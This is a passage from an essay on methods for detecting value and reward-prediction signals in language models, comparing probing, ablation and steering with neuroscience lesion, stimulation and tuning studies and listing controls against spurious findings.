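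The linear probes suffered from leakage between training and test data. For the first probe, each pair of replies gave two rows of data: the difference between their hidden states, and the same difference with its sign reversed. The rows were divided at random, so the test set contained mirror images of training rows, which a probe gets right automatically once it has learned the originals. The second probe read single replies. For 74 per cent of the test replies, the training set contained the other reply from the same pair, with the opposite label. Because the two replies share a whole conversation, the probe gave the test reply the label it had learned for the other one, and its accuracy fell far below 50 per cent. The first version had presented this low accuracy as evidence that the model stores preference as a comparison between replies, not as a property of each one. Kirin has withdrawn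 this evidence.

The last control kept the end of long conversations instead of the beginning and gave half credit for ties, which raised the linear probe's accuracy by four to five points. The second version of the paper had kept only the first 384 tokens, but the two replies in a pair differ only at the end. In 649 of 8,000 test pairs, the probe therefore received two identical inputs, and the scoring rule counted each tie as an error.

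Leakage and drift both cause errors because the analysis treats dependent observations as independent, whether they are two rows made from the same pair or neighbouring trials in one session.

### Checks for a value claim

A researcher who finds a value signal in a network can test it against most of these errors with little extra computation. Méloux and colleagues note that several null models need at most one extra pass through the network. The list combines the remedies above, and extending those from animal studies to language models is again an inference.

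- **Name the rivals first.** These include the probability of choice, the sum of the values on offer, the topic, the length of the text and the position in the prompt. Choose options for which value and its rivals come apart, or put the rivals into the same regression.
- **Keep related data together.** All rows from one pair, task or game belong on the same side of the split. Gilg and colleagues did this for their probe but not entirely for their steering test. Of its 150 pairs, 38 contained a task that they had already used to select the layer, and they settled on the range of strengths to display after seeing the results. A change from 1 to 99 per cent is too large for this to explain, but a small effect might not be.
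- **Swap the options.** Score every pair in both orders, and report the part of the score that does not depend on order.
- **Try to predict value from the text alone.** To test whether hidden states reveal a text's authorship, *Represented but misread* (2026) compares its probes with models that use only short sequences of letters, sequences of words, 14 surface statistics such as sentence length, or the average input embedding.
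- **Match the control items.** *Learning to Read Out* (2026) compares real categories of words with random sets of equally long and equally frequent words. For value, the counterpart would be to shuffle the utilities among tasks of similar length and topic.
- **Run the analysis where the signal should be absent.** Use randomised copies of the network, and values taken from other games or sessions. If the original result is the best of 80 layers, take the best of 80 layers in each copy too.
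- **Test for use separately.** If the claim is that the model chooses by means of the signal, the researcher also has to change the signal and measure what happens to the choices.

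## What lesions, stimulation and brain vocabulary can show

Ablation and steering use the same reasoning as studies of brain damage and electrical stimulation. The gaps in that reasoning are easiest to see in a machine that engineers fully understand.

### Lesions in a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, an early chip that ran the Apple I computer and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. They used a simulation that tracks all 3,510 of the chip's transistors, and studied three video games as its behaviours: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

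They disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Losing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and losing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The remaining 385 were each necessary for only one or two games. Each transistor belongs to a small circuit that does something simple, such as adding two binary digits, so a neuroscientist who concluded from these results that the chip contains "Donkey Kong transistors" would be wrong. Suppose that a lesion makes an adder fail only when it has to carry a digit, and that only Donkey Kong needs such a sum while it starts up. The lesion will then stop only Donkey Kong, although the adder isn't specific to that game.

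The tuning analysis was misleading in a similar way. Jonas and Kording treated each switch of a transistor from off to on as a spike and compared the spike rate with the brightness of the latest pixel. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, but the chip's design shows that they are not directly involved in setting it. The tuning probably came from differences between stages of the game, much as slow drift can make a neuron look like a value cell.

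Jonas and Kording acknowledge that brains are noisier and more redundant than chips, and that a typical neuron has far more inputs than a transistor. They also think lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation instead of running a whole game. Solving a mathematics problem is more like running a game, so the "value neurons" of Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, whose removal severely impaired a model's performance in mathematics, may be necessary for some simpler operation that the mathematics depends on.

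### Trained networks as a testing ground

Lindsay argues that trained networks are a fairer test of these methods than a chip, because they resemble brains more closely. Nobody knows in advance how such a network solves its task, which Lindsay considers an advantage because researchers who know the answer may steer an analysis towards it without noticing. Without a known answer, researchers can still check an analysis by testing a new prediction from it on the network. If the prediction fails, the analysis has produced only a plausible story. In *Testing Methods of Neural Systems Understanding*, Lindsay and Bau (2023) also call for neuroscientists to test their tools on artificial networks.

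Neuroscientists long concentrated on neurons with clear preferences, assuming that these matter most. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) describes experiments that challenge this assumption. Researchers removed units from image classifiers and measured the loss of accuracy. How strongly a unit preferred one class of image was only weakly related to how much accuracy fell when it was removed. Even for the class whose accuracy fell most, the correlation was only about 0.22 in magnitude. If the same holds for value, a unit clearly tuned to value may be no more important for choice than one whose response is hard to interpret.

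Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) argue in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* that finding a part that matters is not yet an explanation. They cite research on how language models recall facts, in which locating the layers that carry a fact did not reliably tell researchers where to edit the model to change it. They want an account of what the system computes, the steps it takes, and how its parts carry out each step. They also want severe tests, which would probably reveal that a proposed mechanism is absent if it is. Researchers can check whether a method is severe by trying it on a system of known design. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein did this with their simulated learner that never computes action values, and the standard regression failed the test.

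### Redundancy and general damage

Ablation can make an important signal look unimportant. Méloux and colleagues point out that when researchers remove one pathway, others may take over, which some call the hydra effect. If either of two pathways is enough to produce a choice, removing one at a time changes nothing, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that neither matters. Such redundancy could explain why Gemma made nearly the same choices after Gilg and colleagues removed their preference direction, but it is also possible that Gemma did not use the direction at all. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would have to find the other pathways and remove them along with the direction.

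Ablation can also do so much damage that every function fails. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025), researchers silenced three neurons in Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and the model answered simple questions, such as what the capital of France is, with garbled characters. Someone who had tested only its choices between gambles might have concluded that these neurons compute value. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) calls it a paradox that language models spread information redundantly yet can lose a specific ability when a few critical circuits fail.

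The usual control is to remove an equal number of random units, which is easy to pass because most units matter little. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), which compares how lesions affect a model's reading and writing, uses a stricter control. It accounts for how far each lesion shifts the model's next-token probabilities overall, so that a severe lesion is not mistaken for a specific one. Even so, the researchers withdrew two of their measures. One depended on an arbitrary scale, and the other could be explained by a term shared by the reading and writing scores.

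### What a double dissociation adds

When a lesion impairs mathematics but spares factual recall, mathematics may simply be more fragile, which was one possible explanation for the damage caused by removing the value neurons. To rule this out, neuropsychologists look for a second lesion that impairs recall but spares mathematics. Together the two results form a double dissociation, which a difference in fragility cannot explain.

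*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports this pattern in six models. For each of 46 tasks, the researchers identified the 0.1 per cent of neurons that seemed to contribute most. Removing the neurons for one language task lowered performance on other language tasks by 20.4 per cent, but on tasks in other domains by less than 0.5 per cent. Removing neurons for physical reasoning lowered performance in that domain by 16.0 per cent. Models without the language neurons made grammatical errors but reasoned largely as before, while those without the physical reasoning neurons reached wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences.

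*Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) compares neurons that process grammars built from nested phrases with neurons that process artificial grammars based on word position. Removing either set had selective effects in some models, but not in Llama-2 or the smallest Qwen-2.

A double dissociation shows that two tasks depend on partly different components, but not that either component is dedicated to its task. In the microprocessor, some transistors were necessary only for Donkey Kong and others only for Space Invaders, though none was dedicated to either game. The result for language and physical reasoning is more convincing because neurons selected on one task also mattered for other tasks of the same kind. For value, researchers could look for units whose removal makes a model's choices between tasks erratic but leaves it able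 to judge which task is longer. To show a double dissociation, they would also need to find a second set with the opposite effect.

### Steering beyond the normal range

Steering can put a model into a state that it would never reach by itself. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, separate two effects of steering, using pairs of valid answers of which one shows the target quality (A) and the other its opposite (B):

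preference = log [P(A) / P(B)]
competence = log [(P(A) + P(B)) / (1 − P(A) − P(B))]

Competence is high when the model is likely to give either of the valid answers. A hypothetical example shows why researchers need both measures:

| Steering | P(A) | P(B) | Odds of A over B | Chance of a valid answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1 to 1 | 90% |
| Moderate | 0.81 | 0.09 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
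| Strong | 0.18 | 0.002 | 90 to 1 | 18% |

Judged by the odds alone, strong steering produces the clearest preference, yet the model now mostly writes something that is not an answer.

In experiments on a Gemma and a Qwen model, preference at first rose in proportion to the strength of steering and then levelled off. Competence was highest with almost no steering and fell as the strength increased. The researchers propose that a model's hidden states normally stay within a limited region, and that later layers cannot properly process a state pushed too far outside it. Curves derived from this idea fit the measurements closely, but this evidence is indirect, since another mechanism might produce similar curves. If the explanation is right, the small pushes Gilg and colleagues used to steer Gemma are easier to interpret than the much larger ones in the study of emotion vectors.

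Even moderate steering can fail on individual examples. If it raises a score by 30 points in two thirds of cases and lowers it by 30 in the rest, the average still rises by 10. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) studied this variation using 36 sets of questions about a model's behaviour and personality. Each steering direction was the average difference between hidden states for answers that showed a behaviour and answers that did not. Steering was more reliable when the individual differences pointed the same way and when the two kinds of answer were well separated along the average direction. Braun concludes that steering becomes unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

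Braun also worded the training prompts in seven different ways. The resulting directions clearly differed but worked about equally well. Successful steering therefore does not show that a researcher has found the model's own representation of value, because other directions might have the same effect.

### Value signals for learning

Even when an intervention works as intended, researchers have to determine what the signal is for. A brain could use expected reward to choose between actions or to learn from their results. Miller, Botvinick and colleagues (2022), in *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice*, separated these uses with a two-step task. A rat first poked its nose into one of two choice ports. Each choice port led to one of two outcome ports 80 per cent of the time and to the other 20 per cent. The rat then had to visit the outcome port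 it had been assigned. One outcome port gave water with a probability of 80 per cent and the other with a probability of 20 per cent, and these probabilities swapped at unpredictable times.

Suppose a rat has learned to expect water 70 per cent of the time at the left outcome port and 30 per cent at the right one. The choice port that leads left 80 per cent of the time is then worth 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62, and the other is worth 0.38. A neuron that helps the rat choose should track the values of the choice ports, while one that helps the rat learn should track the value of the outcome port it has reached, where the rat has no choice to make.

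Miller and colleagues recorded 477 single neurons or small clusters in the orbitofrontal cortex of six rats. While the rats were at the outcome port, the activity of 36 per cent of them tracked that port's value. At most 7 per cent tracked the difference in value between the choice ports, and 13 per cent tracked the value of the chosen port. In nine other rats, the researchers used light to silence the region. Silencing it during the outcome made the next choice less dependent on past outcomes, but silencing it between the reward and the next choice had no detectable effect.

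The details also fit a role in learning. In a simplified form of the researchers' model, the rat updates its estimate by

new value = a × old value + b × reward

The old value sums up earlier outcomes, so if silencing the region reduces a, it should weaken the influence of those outcomes but not that of the latest reward. This is what happened in the rats.

These results conflict with studies of monkeys and mice choosing between drinks, in which disturbing the same region disrupted the choice on that trial. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* also describes lesion and inactivation results as conflicting. Miller and colleagues suggest that the species may differ, or that the region matters only for choices between different kinds of goods, though some experiments with flavoured rewards in rats are evidence against the second explanation. The region might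 also serve the same function in both tasks but at different times, revising the animal's plan after an outcome in one and after an offer in the other.

Researchers could run a similar experiment on a language model. In the two-step game that Llama played, they could switch off the prediction-error feature while the model reads how many points it has earned and, in a separate run, just before it moves. If only the first intervention impaired later moves, the feature would more likely be used for learning from the prompt than for choosing a move.

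### Choosing without values

Some neuroscientists doubt that choice normally depends on value. Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, accept that the brain can compute values in a common currency when it needs to, but doubt that it does so by default. Economists often treat value as a convenient way to describe choices. Milton Friedman compared decision-makers to a skilled billiards player who doesn't know geometry but makes shots as if he had used it. Hayden and Niv think neuroscientists have too readily assumed that value is also a quantity in the brain. Attention, planned movements and vigour also correlate with value, so neurons that seem to signal value may be signalling one of these instead.

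People can also choose by simple rules. Take someone who rents the cheaper of two flats if the rents differ by more than £50 and otherwise takes the one with the shorter commute:

| Flat | Rent | Commute |
|---|---|---|
| A | £500 | 60 minutes |
| B | £540 | 40 minutes |
| C | £580 | 20 minutes |

If a person prefers B to A and C to B, but A to C, no set of values can produce all three choices, although a researcher who saw only one or two of them could easily fit values to them. Hayden and Niv also point out that different ways of measuring a person's preferences often disagree, which would be surprising if they all drew on one stored value. They propose that brains often learn directly which action to take, as some reinforcement learning programs do.

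Others still regard valuation as the main job of the orbitofrontal cortex. *Bridging across functional models* (Pessiglione and Daunizeau, 2021) calls the region a "value-making neural network". The strongest evidence for this view comes from stimulating monkeys' brains. According to *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices*, this work causally links offer values to choices. But current passes through all the neurons near the electrode, so it could also disturb a comparison that uses no common scale.

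Because of this dispute, the brain cannot serve as a settled standard for artificial networks. If Hayden and Niv are right, a language model whose choices depended on a single value direction would be less like a brain. Mazeika and colleagues found a very low rate of circular preferences in large models, which counts against simple rules like the one for flats. But this does not show that the models compute values, because other rules can also produce consistent choices.

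### What a name claims

In an animal, a dopamine neuron is a cell that releases dopamine, and it would still be one if neuroscientists discovered that it does not signal reward prediction errors. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou call certain coordinates in a language model dopamine neurons only because they correlate with changes in the chance of success. If that correlation turned out to have another cause, there would be no reason to use the name.

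Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, offer a way to spell out what such a name should imply. They distinguish four properties that researchers look for when they say that neural activity represents something. Applied to a prediction error, these would be:

| Property | What researchers would have to show |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity | The activity carries information about the error |
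| Specificity | Little besides the error changes the activity |
| Invariance | The activity means the same when the topic, wording or kind of reward changes |
| Functionality | Later processing uses the information |

What a response seems to represent depends on which alternatives the researchers consider. Pohl and colleagues give the example of apples that turn red as they ripen. A brain response to colour will seem to represent ripeness unless the experiment includes ripe green apples. A comparable test for a language model would include a paragraph that sounds like a breakthrough but doesn't change the chance of a correct answer.

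The evidence for the coordinates mainly concerns sensitivity, and even that is modest for most layers. The feature that Demircan and colleagues found in Llama has better evidence of functionality, because switching it off changed the model's moves. Neither result justifies assuming that the rest of what neuroscientists believe about dopamine, such as its role in changing connections or in motivation, applies to these models. "A coordinate that correlates with changes in expected success" is a clumsier name, but it describes what the researchers measured.

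### Where the comparison with animals breaks down

Barrett and colleagues list several physical differences between brains and artificial networks. Artificial networks, for example, don't usually communicate in spikes or have to save energy as brains do. These differences limit what we can learn about brains from networks, but three other differences matter more for the study of value.

*Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* describes neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex that respond to an odour associated with a juice, but respond less once the animal has drunk its fill of that juice. Experimenters can use this to test for value, because letting the animal drink its fill lowers the juice's value without changing its taste or smell. A language model has no bodily needs that could be satisfied in this way. Researchers can write in the prompt that it has had enough of a task, but this changes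 the text the model reads, so any change in its hidden states may reflect the new words rather than a change in value.

Learning also differs between brains and language models. A prediction error in a language model's hidden states cannot change the weights while the model chooses, as the two-step game illustrated. The model does not need such a signal during training either, because a program outside the network computes the errors and adjusts the weights.

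Finally, a language model's preferences depend on its persona, whereas a monkey's taste for juice belongs to one animal, even though it shifts with thirst. Researchers who report a model's values therefore have to say which persona they tested. A direction that steers every persona may be part of the model's general mechanism for playing characters rather than part of any one character's preferences.

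### Borrowed methods and native ones

Researchers disagree about how much to borrow from neuroscience. Vilas and colleagues think its methods transfer well if researchers begin with a clear hypothesis, compare it with rival hypotheses and use suitable controls. At a workshop covered by The Transmitter, Grace Lindsay went further and proposed merging the fields that study brains and AI systems into one, called "neural systems understanding", from which neuroscience would probably gain the most.

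Other researchers start from the network itself, an approach known as mechanistic interpretability. Vilas and colleagues describe it as an attempt to study models "without a priori theories". These researchers break a network into its smallest parts, work out what each part does and use the results to explain the whole. They worry that someone who looks for a value signal will find one whether or not the network uses one, and the false value cells in the previous section support this concern. As Barrett and colleagues note, full access to the network also lets them calculate how a tiny change to any weight would affect the output.

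Vilas and colleagues reply that all researchers start with assumptions, because they still have to decide which parts to examine and which behaviours to test. They add that mapping the brain in ever finer detail has explained less than its proponents promised, and that methods developed on small networks may not work on large ones.

Researchers studying value can use each approach to check the other. Neuroscience provides alternative explanations for a supposed value signal, such as that it represents the probability of choice, and tasks that distinguish between them. With access to the weights, researchers can trace which parts of the network write the signal and which parts read it. If a signal correlates with the value of each offer but no later component that affects the choice reads it, the model does not use that signal to choose.
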